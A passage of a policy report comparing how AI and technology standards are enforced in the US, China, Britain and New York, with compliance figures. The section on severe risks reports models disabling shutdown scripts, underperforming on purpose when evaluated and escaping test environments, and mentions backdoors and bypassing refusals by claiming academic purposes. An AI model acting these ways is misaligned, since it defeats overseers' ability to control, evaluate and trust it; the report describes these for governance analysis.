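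Contracts must include these principles. If a vendor breaks them and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The order required the government's budget office to let vendors show compliance through documents, such as test results or the standing instructions they give the model, without handing over the model's weights.

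Truthfulness is somewhat relevant to safety, because an official who relies on a false answer can harm people. But a model could satisfy both the truthfulness and political neutrality principles and still be very good at hacking. Neutrality is also hard to test because people disagree about which answers are neutral, so a vendor can't be sure in advance that it complies.

Two memoranda that the budget office issued in April 2025 address safety more directly. They require agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and maintain suitable human oversight. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Agencies must write contracts that allow them to meet these requirements, and vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without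 its consent. These are sensible precautions for agencies' own use of AI, but they do not require a developer to check whether its model is dangerous when others use it.

The defence department's dispute with Anthropic shows that a buyer can use its purchasing power against a supplier's own safeguards. Anthropic insisted on some limits on how the military could use its model Claude. The department refused them and tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that can exclude a firm from defence work, and the two sides have been fighting over it in court. This reverses the pattern in the cybersecurity contracts, where the buyer demanded precautions from reluctant suppliers. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

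## China's recommended and mandatory AI standards

US officials test frontier models under voluntary agreements and a framework that the public cannot read. Chinese officials also test AI services before launch, but the law requires these tests. The main standard is public and is officially only a recommendation. China also has a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, but many people ignore it.

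### Two classes of standard

The NPC Standing Committee's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) classifies every national standard as either mandatory or recommended. Standards for a single industry or region are always recommended.

| | Mandatory (GB) | Recommended (GB/T) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protecting health, safety, property, national security and the environment, and meeting basic needs of economic and social management | Meeting common technical needs and complementing the mandatory standards |
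| Duty | Nobody may make, sell, import or provide anything that falls short | The state encourages adoption |
| Consequences of a breach | Civil liability, penalties under other laws, a mark on the firm's credit record and sometimes prosecution | Civil liability, but only if the firm has announced that it follows the standard |
| Access to the text | Free | The state promotes free access |

Chinese law requires companies to announce which standards they follow, and their products and services must then meet the technical requirements of those standards. A company is free not to adopt a recommended (GB/T) standard, but it is liable if it announces one and falls short. As with AI companies' safety frameworks, this gives a cautious company a reason to announce as little as it can.

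A buyer can also write a recommended standard into a contract. China Briefing (2026), published by a consultancy that advises foreign firms, expects state-owned enterprises to do this in AI tenders. A regulation can cite the standard too, so that breaching the standard breaches the regulation.

The most important way recommended AI standards gain force is less formal. Chinese laws often state duties in general terms, and officials use recommended standards to judge whether a company has met them. The penalties come from the underlying law. The personal information law, for example, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

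### What the generative AI standard requires

In July 2023 the government issued binding interim measures for generative AI services open to the public. Some duties were vague, such as taking "effective measures" to make output more accurate, and companies needed to know what would satisfy officials.

The national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, TC260, gave them an answer in February 2024. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually known by its number, TC260-003, told companies how to test a service and to submit the results when they filed it with the regulator. It was a technical document, which ranks below even a recommended national standard. Yet within three months the committee could describe it as widely practised in the industry, according to Geopolitechs (2024), in *What's in China's new national standard on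 GAI service safety?*

Its successor is GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the police ministry. The companies therefore helped write tests they would have to pass, as companies did with ASTM's standards for baby walkers and dressers.

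The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", which includes inciting subversion as well as promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

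The main tests are as follows:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the total | At least 98% acceptable |
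| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

A model can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. This limit is less lax than it sounds because the test covers the model's raw output, and a finished service also has filters. The company must keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords for these filters and update it every week.

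The company writes its own questions, but it needs at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14 risks. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three quarters of which concern core values or discrimination. The company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

Because the company also does the testing, it could repeat a test until it passed. If a model would answer 89% of a 2,000-question bank acceptably, just below the pass mark, it would have about a 9% chance of passing on a random draw of 1,000 questions, but about a 37% chance of passing at least once in five draws. Easy questions would help the company even more.

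The tests also include no deliberate attempts to trick the model. Writing about the 2024 draft in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that a model that refuses a direct question about a banned subject might answer when the user claims to be doing academic research. Bit Wise adds that commercial Chinese chatbots can resist such simple tricks in practice.

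TC260-003 was stricter than the new standard in some ways. It required a company that built on somebody else's model to use one already on file with the regulator, which seemed to rule out foreign models such as Meta's Llama. The new standard has no such clause. Under TC260-003, companies were also to take measures such as suspending users who entered illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day, while the new standard lets each company set its own limit. Most of the sample sizes are now in an appendix "for reference", although the 90% pass rate is still in the main text. The new standard also adds a requirement that companies regularly check their models for backdoors, hidden triggers that let an attacker control a model's behaviour.

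### From test to launch

An imaginary company wants to launch a text chatbot. Its staff read 4,000 items of training data and find 120 unacceptable, a pass rate of 97%, which is enough to pass. They judge 930 of the model's 1,000 answers acceptable, which also passes. The model refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%), but it also refuses 21 of the 300 harmless ones (7%), so it fails for being too cautious. The harmless questions cover subjects such as Chinese history and culture, which a nervous developer might prefer the model not to discuss. After more training, the model refuses only 12 of the harmless questions and passes, so the company can write its report.

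Under TC260-003, the assessment report must record "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" for each requirement, with evidence or reasons. The company can depart from a requirement if it proves that another measure is equally safe, which is one practical difference between TC260-003 and a mandatory standard. If the company does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal review must sign the report.

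The company then files the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reconstructed this process from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. A company usually starts with an ordinary algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. For a public chatbot, it must then complete a second, much harder filing. It submits its safety report, list of blocked keywords, test questions and other documents, and gives accounts on the unreleased service to the regulator's provincial office.

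Officials, or possibly contractors working for them, then test the chatbot themselves. If they dislike its answers, the company retrains the model and tries again, sometimes several times. One lawyer said it isn't really possible to fail, but a company can get stuck in this cycle for a long time.

Provincial offices often demand better scores than the standard requires, according to the technology company NetEase, which advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to aim for a refusal rate of 97%. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has some reason to make the process sound difficult.

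Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many companies now only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The accounts of repeated testing support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots in 2024. But the lawyers contradicted one another on some points. The regulator also promised in August 2024 to streamline the process, so registration may have become easier since.

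GB/T 45654 is binding in practice on a company that wants to offer a public chatbot in China. The law requires the company to file, and officials expect results like those from the standard's tests, though no law requires those particular tests.

### What the filing numbers show

The number of filed services has grown quickly:

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
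|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | Not given |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |

The figures for the end of 2024 come from Digital Policy Alert and those for the end of 2025 from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The second column covers products that call a model already on file. China Briefing gives a much larger total of over 6,000, but that includes the easier algorithm registrations.

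These numbers show that many companies take part and that the process has not stopped hundreds of services from launching. They do not give a pass rate, because the regulator publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, of which about 45% had completed the filing. The others had not necessarily failed, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to launch them publicly.

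A successful filing is also weak evidence that a company met every requirement. Officials with a test account can see how a chatbot answers, but they can't easily see what went into its training data. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and respecting copyright are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could use forbidden data and conceal it. Compliance with the oil tanker rules likewise depended on what inspectors could see.

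Chinese officials admit some of these gaps. In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, of the regulator's data and technology centre, said China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, 央广网. GB/T 45654 already required companies to look for backdoors themselves, so presumably nobody was checking the quality of that work.

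CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates these standards into English, considers it unclear how far Chinese companies will follow them while rushing to develop new models. The centre also found that the authorities often publish the full text months late, and outsiders can't check conformity until they do. Two related standards on training data were final in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of either by that December.

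Researchers could test compliance fairly cheaply by writing their own bank of 2,000 questions, putting them to a random sample of filed chatbots and counting the acceptable answers. Scores should be well above 90%, because the test would cover the finished services, including their filters. Low scores would suggest that companies had become less strict after filing or had never met the standard.

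### The mandatory labelling standard

GB 45438-2025 was China's first mandatory national standard on AI. It took effect on 1 September 2025 alongside government measures on labelling AI-generated content, and is meant to stop people from mistaking synthetic content for real content. It specifies details such as the size of visible labels and how to write hidden information into different types of file.

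The measures impose duties on everyone who handles the content. A company that generates a video must add a visible label if the video could mislead the public, and must always add hidden data that identifies its origin. App stores must check an app's labelling before they list it. A platform such as Douyin must look for AI-generated uploads and label any it finds or suspects. The user who uploads the video must declare that AI made it.

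Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) examined how each group had behaved after nearly ten months. The companies that generate content label it, but their methods depend on their commercial interests. The measures let a user ask for a version without the visible label, if the company and the user have agreed who must label it and the company keeps records for at least six months. One ByteDance service explains these conditions to users who make the request. Another, Dreamina, gives premium subscribers the version without the visible label. A third, Seedance 2.0, is for customers overseas and omits the visible label by default. People in China can reach it through a VPN.

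Selling an unmarked version can therefore be legal. But in April 2026 the regulator penalised the apps Dreamina, CapCut and Maoxiang for failing to label AI content properly, TechNode reported. The regulator told local officials to use measures such as formal warnings, correction orders and summonses to interviews.

Platforms have a harder job because a screenshot or a change of format can remove the hidden data they would otherwise read. They then have to rely on human reviewers and on software that estimates whether AI made an image. Commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully synthetic images scored only 55% when AI had altered part of a real image.

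In February 2026 a ChinaTalk researcher found many unlabelled AI videos on the social media platform Rednote. Zilan Qian, writing for the Oxford China Policy Lab, still found many there and on WeChat in early June, after another official campaign had begun. Both searches were informal and can't show what share of AI videos lacked labels, but violations were evidently easy to find.

Platforms also mislabel human work as AI-generated. Artists have complained about this so often that some now livestream their drawing to prove that a human did it. A platform that lowered its threshold for flagging suspected AI content would catch more synthetic videos but would also mislabel more human work. GB 45438 does not set a minimum detection accuracy, so each platform decides how to balance the two errors.

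Some users remove visible labels with free tools from GitHub or paid services on the shopping site Taobao. Some AI companies also offer watermark removers that work on the marks they add themselves. Users may want to pass off a fake as real, or just want a picture without a logo in the corner.

### Counting removals

Official figures for 2026 describe a great deal of enforcement:

| Period | Who acted | What they reported |
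|---|---|---|
| About a month to 21 March | Six large platforms | Over 37,000 videos removed, over 3,400 accounts suspended and labels added to over 600,000 videos |
| January to mid-May | The CAC | Over 520,000 short videos taken down, over 68,000 accounts penalised and 54 notices issued |
| January to April | Rednote | Over a million cases of AI misuse, including over 800,000 AI-run accounts and nearly 150,000 fake posts |

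The first row comes from MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026), the second from Yicai Global (2026) and the third from the Oxford China Policy Lab. The rows overlap in time and possibly in content, so adding them up could count some cases twice. None of them is a count of breaches of GB 45438. The campaign behind the first row also covered staged marketing and invented dramas passed off as real, and most of Rednote's cases concerned automated accounts.

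The number of videos removed does not show how many people follow the labelling requirement. The rate of conformity is the share of all AI videos that are correctly labelled, and removal counts include neither the correctly labelled videos nor the total. If removals double, the cause could be more violations or better detection.

The totals also look less impressive given the scale of the Chinese internet, where users upload over 130 million videos a day. If 1% of these were AI-generated and unlabelled, there would be 1.3 million new violations every day, more than twice the 520,000 videos taken down since January. The true share is unknown. To estimate it, researchers would have to find out how a random sample of uploads was made, which is difficult for the same reasons that detection is.

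The number of added labels is perhaps the most encouraging figure. The six platforms labelled about 16 videos for each one they removed, so viewers got more information, although not all of the labels concerned AI. The number of videos the platforms missed is again unknown.

### Market entry and millions of users

The recommended standard GB/T 45654 may well constrain companies more than the mandatory standard GB 45438 constrains users. The regulator added 446 generative AI services to its national list in 2025, few enough for officials to test each one, but nobody can examine 130 million videos a day that closely.

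In the earlier inequality, a check at market entry raises both p and L. Suppose officials have an 80% chance of noticing that a chatbot fails the tests, and the resulting delay would cost the company 10 million yuan. The expected loss is 8 million yuan, which would pay for a lot of testing. A user who posts an unlabelled video might have a one-in-1,000 chance of losing an account worth 500 yuan to them. That expected loss is half a yuan, which is too small for some users to tick a box to avoid it.

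The evidence for this is suggestive. Companies retrained their chatbots until officials were satisfied, and NetEase advised its customers to exceed the standard's minimum scores, while users and some companies look for ways to avoid labelling. But no study has measured compliance with either standard, and the two differ in incentives as well as in when officials check them. Companies have their own reasons to keep their chatbots out of political trouble, whereas a label can make a video less valuable to the person posting it.

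The comparison also makes the recommended standard look stronger than it is, because its force comes from a mandatory filing. If companies could launch without filing, they could treat GB/T 45654 as advice. US defence suppliers were in roughly that position when they assessed their own compliance.

A fairer test of checks at market entry is whether companies, rather than users, follow the labelling rules. There are few companies that generate content, and app stores are supposed to check their labelling before listing an app. The penalties for Dreamina and the two other apps suggest that these checks don't always ensure labelling. A company can change its labels after the check, and the checks may be superficial. Because these companies are few, they are easier to find and punish than people who crop out a watermark.

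Some providers also avoid the check. The regulator has run campaigns to find AI services that skipped the filing, and a company can launch abroad first while it waits for approval at home. So a check at market entry seems to work best on companies that need the Chinese market, for requirements that officials can test by using the service, and around the time of launch.

The effect of GB/T 45654 itself could still be small. Chinese websites had to censor political content long before chatbots existed, and AI companies would surely have censored it too without a bank of 2,000 questions. The standard may have changed how companies test their models more than it changed the models' output.

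### Loss of control and other severe risks

The filing system could in principle cover much more dangerous abilities, since officials can already keep a model off the public market. TC260-003 told companies to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or copy and modify itself, and to watch for AI being used to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it included no test for any of these. GB/T 45654 leaves this passage out, and none of the 31 risks it lists specifically concerns such abilities.

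China's committee on cybersecurity standards has instead dealt with these risks in a separate series of governance frameworks, which it has revised every September since 2024. Version 2.0 added loss of control to the list of risks and recommended a system for assessing AI safety. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the science of measuring these risks was still immature, in China and elsewhere.

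TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, is much more explicit. One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times. The framework cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, performed worse on purpose when they noticed that someone was evaluating them, or broke out of a test environment and entered real systems to improve their scores. The preface also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction could exceed what humans can foresee and control.

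The listed risks are much the same as those Western AI companies describe in their safety frameworks. But neither the principle nor the list specifies which test a company should run or what result would count as a failure. By contrast, GB/T 45654 specifies how often a chatbot may refuse harmless questions about Chinese customs.

Framework 3.0 is not mandatory. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products. If they do, it could come to bind companies as TC260-003 did. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped write the framework, says the plan is to combine companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, according to 央广网. In July the committee also published a draft standard for grading AI applications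 on a five-level risk scale, and the government could later attach heavier duties to that scale.

Chinese officials may not be in a hurry to address the risk of AI escaping human control. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could do so but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That report came out before Framework 3.0, and the official view may have changed. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, a more immediate danger that the content tests don't cover.

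In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary AI safety commitments through an industry alliance. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models. It is hard to know what these commitments changed, because there seems to be no study that scores the companies as Wang and colleagues scored the signatories of the White House commitments.

METR's list of 12 developers with a published safety framework contains no Chinese company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) also lists no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These companies may have unpublished internal rules, but outsiders can't check them.

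Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI promised under the Seoul commitments to publish safety frameworks, but missed the deadline. All three helped to draft GB/T 45654 or its forerunner, so they evidently have staff who can turn a broad safety goal into a written procedure. They must file with regulators to offer their chatbots to the public in China, whereas missing the Seoul deadline had very few consequences for them. Several Western signatories missed it too, so the reason is probably not specific to China.

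Adding severe risks to the filing tests would give these companies a much stronger incentive to address those risks, but the current method of testing with a bank of questions would not be enough. The questions can show whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, but they can't reliably detect a model that hides its abilities from evaluators, which is one of the dangers Framework 3.0 describes. The filing also covers only services offered to the public, so a company could use a dangerous model internally, or release its weights abroad, without officials having tested it.

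## Legal force in UK device security and New York hiring audits

Researchers began counting how many companies followed one provision of Britain's voluntary device security code soon after it was introduced, and continued after the code became law. Few voluntary standards have a compliance record from both before and after they became compulsory. New York City, by contrast, made bias audits of automated hiring tools compulsory in 2023, but very few employers appear to have published one.

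### How the UK code became law

The UK Government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) contained 13 voluntary guidelines for internet-connected products such as baby monitors, door locks and smart speakers (the "internet of things", or IoT). It gave priority to three: no universal default passwords, a public way to report security flaws, and regular software updates. Inside Global Tech's *IoT Update* (2018) noted that the government had changed every "must" in the draft to "shall" or "should".

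The second guideline is the easiest to track over time. Outside researchers often find flaws in products, but their warnings may never reach an engineer if the manufacturer gives them nobody to contact. The code therefore asked companies to publish a point of contact and to act on reports "in a timely manner". It described 90 days as the usual upper limit.

ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code's approach into a standard, EN 303 645. The UK later used the June 2020 version in its law. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act (the PSTI Act) in December 2022, and the UK Government's 2023 regulations under the Act took effect on 29 April 2024.

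Only the three priority guidelines became law, and the one on reporting flaws became narrower. A manufacturer must publish a contact for reporting flaws and say when people who report one will receive an acknowledgement and progress updates. It must provide this information free, in English and without asking for personal details. But the requirement sets no deadline for fixing the flaw. A manufacturer can meet this legal duty by following the matching provision of the ETSI standard.

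The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, with further daily penalties for continued breaches. Retailers must also check that products comply, for example by getting a statement of compliance from the manufacturer. A court can order the seizure of products that don't comply.

### Eight surveys of manufacturers

The security consultancy Copper Horse has surveyed manufacturers every year since 2018 for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. Its researchers list popular products from large retailers around the world, then search each manufacturer's website for a public way to report flaws. Since 2020 they have also recorded whether the manufacturer says how quickly it will respond, a disclosure they expected the law to require.

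Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, give the whole series of percentages, and the earlier reports give the numbers behind them:

| Survey year | Manufacturers in the sample | With a way to report flaws | Also stating response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 330 | 32 (9.7%) | Not tested |
| 2019 | 330 | 44 (13.3%) | Not tested |
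| 2020 | 338 | 64 (18.9%) | 4 (1.2%) |
| 2021 | 315 | 68 (21.6%) | 21 (6.7%) |
| 2022 | 332 | 90 (27.1%) | 34 (10.2%) |
| 2023 | 446 | 107 (24.0%) | 42 (9.4%) |
| 2024 | 458 | 163 (35.6%) | 97 (21.2%) |
| 2025 | 491 | 199 (40.5%) | 136 (27.7%) |

Copper Horse's chief executive, David Rogers, wrote the UK code, according to the IoT Security Foundation (2020), so he has an interest in its success. But Copper Horse publishes its data, and anyone can check whether a company has such a page.

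Only the 2018 and 2019 surveys cover exactly the same companies. The researchers did the first in August 2018, two months before the final code, and the second in August 2019, ten months after it. The IoT Security Foundation's *Consumer IoT* (2020) reported the 2019 result the following March. Twelve more companies had a way to report flaws in 2019 than in 2018, an increase of less than four percentage points. Some of them would probably have added one without the code, since an international standard for handling such reports already existed.

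After that, changes in the sample affect the trend. In 2020 the researchers added products such as laptops, whose makers were already good at vulnerability disclosure. Without the new product categories, the share of companies with a disclosure policy would have been 16.3%, not 18.9%, according to the IoT Security Foundation's *Vendors must do better when it comes to vulnerability disclosure*. The foundation's *The Contemporary Use of Vulnerability Disclosure in IoT* (2021) found only four more companies with a policy than the year before, in a smaller sample.

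The fall in 2023 similarly came from newly added companies. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and Rogers, 2023) reported that 27.1% of companies had a disclosure policy in 2022. For the 2023 edition, Panesar and colleagues searched more retailers and added 121 manufacturers, only six of which had one. Among the companies already in the sample, the share rose to 31.1%.

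Companies also leave the sample when they close or stop selling connected products. In 2025, 35 left. If none of them had a policy, their departure alone would have raised the share of companies with one from 35.6% the previous year to 38.5%. But 24 companies already in the sample also gained a policy that year, while five lost one.

### Did the law make a difference?

Manufacturers knew years ahead that a law was coming. In March 2020 the IoT Security Foundation expected it to take effect that year, but manufacturers ended up with four more years to prepare. Some were probably preparing for the law during that time, so the growth from 2020 to 2023 can't all be attributed to a voluntary code, and comparing 2023 with 2024 would miss part of the law's effect.

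*The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) found that the share of companies with a policy rose by 11.6 percentage points between 2023 and 2024. The share had risen by about four points a year between 2018 and 2022, and it rose by five in 2025. New companies alone can't explain the 2024 jump. There were 56 more policies than in 2023, and the researchers had added only 34 companies, so more than 20 of the policies must have come from companies already in the sample.

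The contents of the policies changed too. The UK law requires policies to state response times, which many companies had left out. Fewer than 40% of manufacturers with a policy stated them in 2022 and 2023, compared with 60% in 2024 and 68% in 2025. An influx of obscure manufacturers with no policy would not affect these percentages, so they are better evidence of the law's effect than the headline figures.

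Companies with headquarters in Europe, which includes the UK in these surveys, also improved faster than others:

| Headquarters | With a policy, 2023 | With a policy, 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 19 of 101 (19%) | 47 of 118 (40%) | +21 |
| North America | 50 of 172 (29%) | 65 of 173 (38%) | +9 |
| Asia | 38 of 153 (25%) | 50 of 147 (34%) | +9 |

European companies are presumably more likely to sell in Britain, so this would be expected if the British law mattered. But they were also preparing for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became final in 2024 and will apply in full from December 2027. Both laws call for a way to report flaws, and the surveys can't separate their effects.

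Some companies made it fairly clear that they were responding to the Act. Casio had no way for people to report security flaws in 2023, but by 2024 it had a page entitled "PSTI Report a Vulnerability". Neve and Rogers list about a dozen other companies that mentioned the Act on their websites. Citing the Act, Hoover announced that it would block new users from one of its apps on the day the law took effect. A mandatory standard can therefore also raise conformity by leading companies to withdraw products or features from the market.

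The law probably sped up a change that was already under way. Its effect is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many companies would have adopted a policy in 2024 without it.

### Products in UK shops

Many of the 491 manufacturers in the 2025 survey may not sell in Britain, in which case they can ignore the PSTI Act. The 40.5% is therefore not a compliance rate. A second set of figures comes closer to one. Since 2022 the researchers have also checked the makers of popular connected products at particular shops:

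| Shops | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon UK, Currys and John Lewis | 12 of 17 (71%) | 23 of 41 (56%) | 31 of 45 (69%) | 39 of 45 (87%) |
| The same three plus Argos, Smyths Toys and Tesco | – | – | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| Five shops in France, Germany, Italy and Spain | – | 38 of 67 (57%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| Three US shops | – | 22 of 58 (38%) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

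In 2025, 86% of the manufacturers behind popular products in UK shops had a policy, compared with 41% of manufacturers worldwide. Most of this 46-point gap should not be credited to the law, because the gap was already 43 points in 2022, before the law took effect. Large shops stock well-known brands, which were more likely to have a policy anyway.

The change over time is more informative, though the samples are small. Between 2023 and 2024, the share rose by 13 points at Amazon UK, Currys and John Lewis, five points at the continental shops and seven at the American ones. The 2024 sample had 45 manufacturers, so each represents about two points, and a handful of companies could account for the difference.

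By 2025 the American shops had caught up with the continental ones without a comparable law in force, partly because the researchers changed their method. They looked at 29 manufacturers at Walmart in 2024 but capped each shop at 15 in 2025. If the cap mostly removed less popular brands, Walmart's rise from 28% to 73% exaggerates the improvement.

Another reason is that manufacturers sell the same products in several countries. A company that writes a policy for the British market usually puts it on a website that Americans can read, so it also counts as an adopter at Walmart. King and Lenox faced a similar problem in studying the chemical industry's code, which may have changed the behaviour of companies outside it. If the UK law improved products in American shops, the American figures make its effect look smaller than it was.

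The UK figures also overstate compliance with the law because they count any policy, including those without response times. In 2022, 12 of the 17 manufacturers had a policy, but only seven stated response times. The later reports don't repeat that test for the shops. But the figures also count each manufacturer equally, however much it sells. If the biggest sellers are more likely to have a policy, more than 86% of the devices people buy may come from a company with one.

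Amazon was the weakest UK shop. In 2025, the year after the law took effect, six of the 15 popular manufacturers sold there still offered no way to report a flaw. Currys, John Lewis and Argos had no such manufacturers. A shop that chooses its own stock can require a statement of compliance from each supplier, while an online marketplace has far more sellers to check, some of which vanish within a year. At Walmart, the researchers found that one connected-device brand's website sold trousers, and that a vehicle tracker had no brand.

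### Adoption without a law

Two other groups of companies improved without this law. Consumer Reports' *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* (2025) surveyed 75 makers of smart home products, presumably all well known enough to interest American shoppers. The number without an easy-to-find security contact fell from 21 to ten in a year. Several confirmed that they had added a contact after Consumer Reports published its first results.

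Publicity seems to have worked quickly there, at least for the easiest part of the task, adding an email address, which a company can do in an afternoon. The number of companies with a formal policy for handling reports, which commits staff to answering them, stayed at 51.

Copper Horse also tracks about 50 makers of connected devices for businesses. The PSTI Act covers consumer products, yet 71% of these companies had a policy in 2021 and 92% had one in 2024. The researchers suggest that this market is more mature. Business customers may also ask about security before they buy, which few people do when buying a smart light bulb. If so, the law was most useful where buyers weren't already asking about security.

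### What a published contact is worth

The surveys check whether a contact exists. The researchers don't test it, because a message without a real flaw to report would waste the company's time. Casio passed both parts of the 2024 test even though it had set the permissions on its reporting form wrongly and nobody outside the company could open it. ADT wrote on its UK website that manufacturers must provide a public contact for reporting flaws, but the researchers couldn't find one for ADT there. Tefal printed a link to its policy in product manuals, but the link was dead by 2025.

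Panesar and colleagues also found that some new adopters keep their policies in the legal section of their websites, where security researchers are unlikely to look. They wonder whether this is "tick-box compliance". A few companies use a service that publishes how quickly they respond to reports. The exercise bike maker Peloton answered within the recommended time in only 11% of cases, and the barbecue maker Weber in 33%. Some flaws take a long time to investigate, so slow replies don't always mean neglect, but a policy does little for customers if nobody reads the reports.

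No survey shows whether the law made devices safer. That would require data on how many reported flaws companies fixed, how quickly they fixed them, and how many attacks the fixes prevented. The law also lets a company publish a contact, acknowledge every report on schedule, and then take a year to fix the flaw.

There is also little public sign of enforcement. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the product regulator, can issue recall notices and penalties, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. OPSS listed its published enforcement actions for April 2025 to March 2026 under two headings, construction products and product safety, with no separate heading for connected devices. It may have dealt with manufacturers of those devices informally. But companies evidently adopted policies without a well-known fine to prompt them.

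### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions. Such a tool might score CVs or recorded interviews. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before they use it. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

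The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 / 40, or 0.75. As a rule of thumb, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using this tool as long as it publishes the ratio.

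For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of employers appeared to be obeying the law.

The true rate could be much higher or lower, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's narrow interpretation, a tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to override conclusions that people reached on other grounds. An employer can conclude that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

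If only 20 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, the 18 audits would mean 90% compliance, but if 200 did, compliance would be 9%. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" to mean that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or isn't covered by it.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but an employer with a poor result has a strong reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law never covered it. The researchers suggest that this discretion may explain the good scores. Published audits may therefore not be representative of hiring software in general.

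New York City did little to enforce its hiring audit law, Local Law 144. According to *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received two in the law's first two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

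The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. They could not confirm that all of these were violations, for the same reason that the students couldn't, but the difference suggests that the department's review was not very thorough.

### Why a missing page means more in Britain

Both laws require companies to post information on a public website, and an outsider can look for it within minutes. In Britain, a missing page is usually enough to identify a breach, because the Act covers most connected consumer products on sale there and the exceptions are easily recognised types, such as laptops, cars and medical devices. In New York, coverage depends on how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, which only the employer knows.

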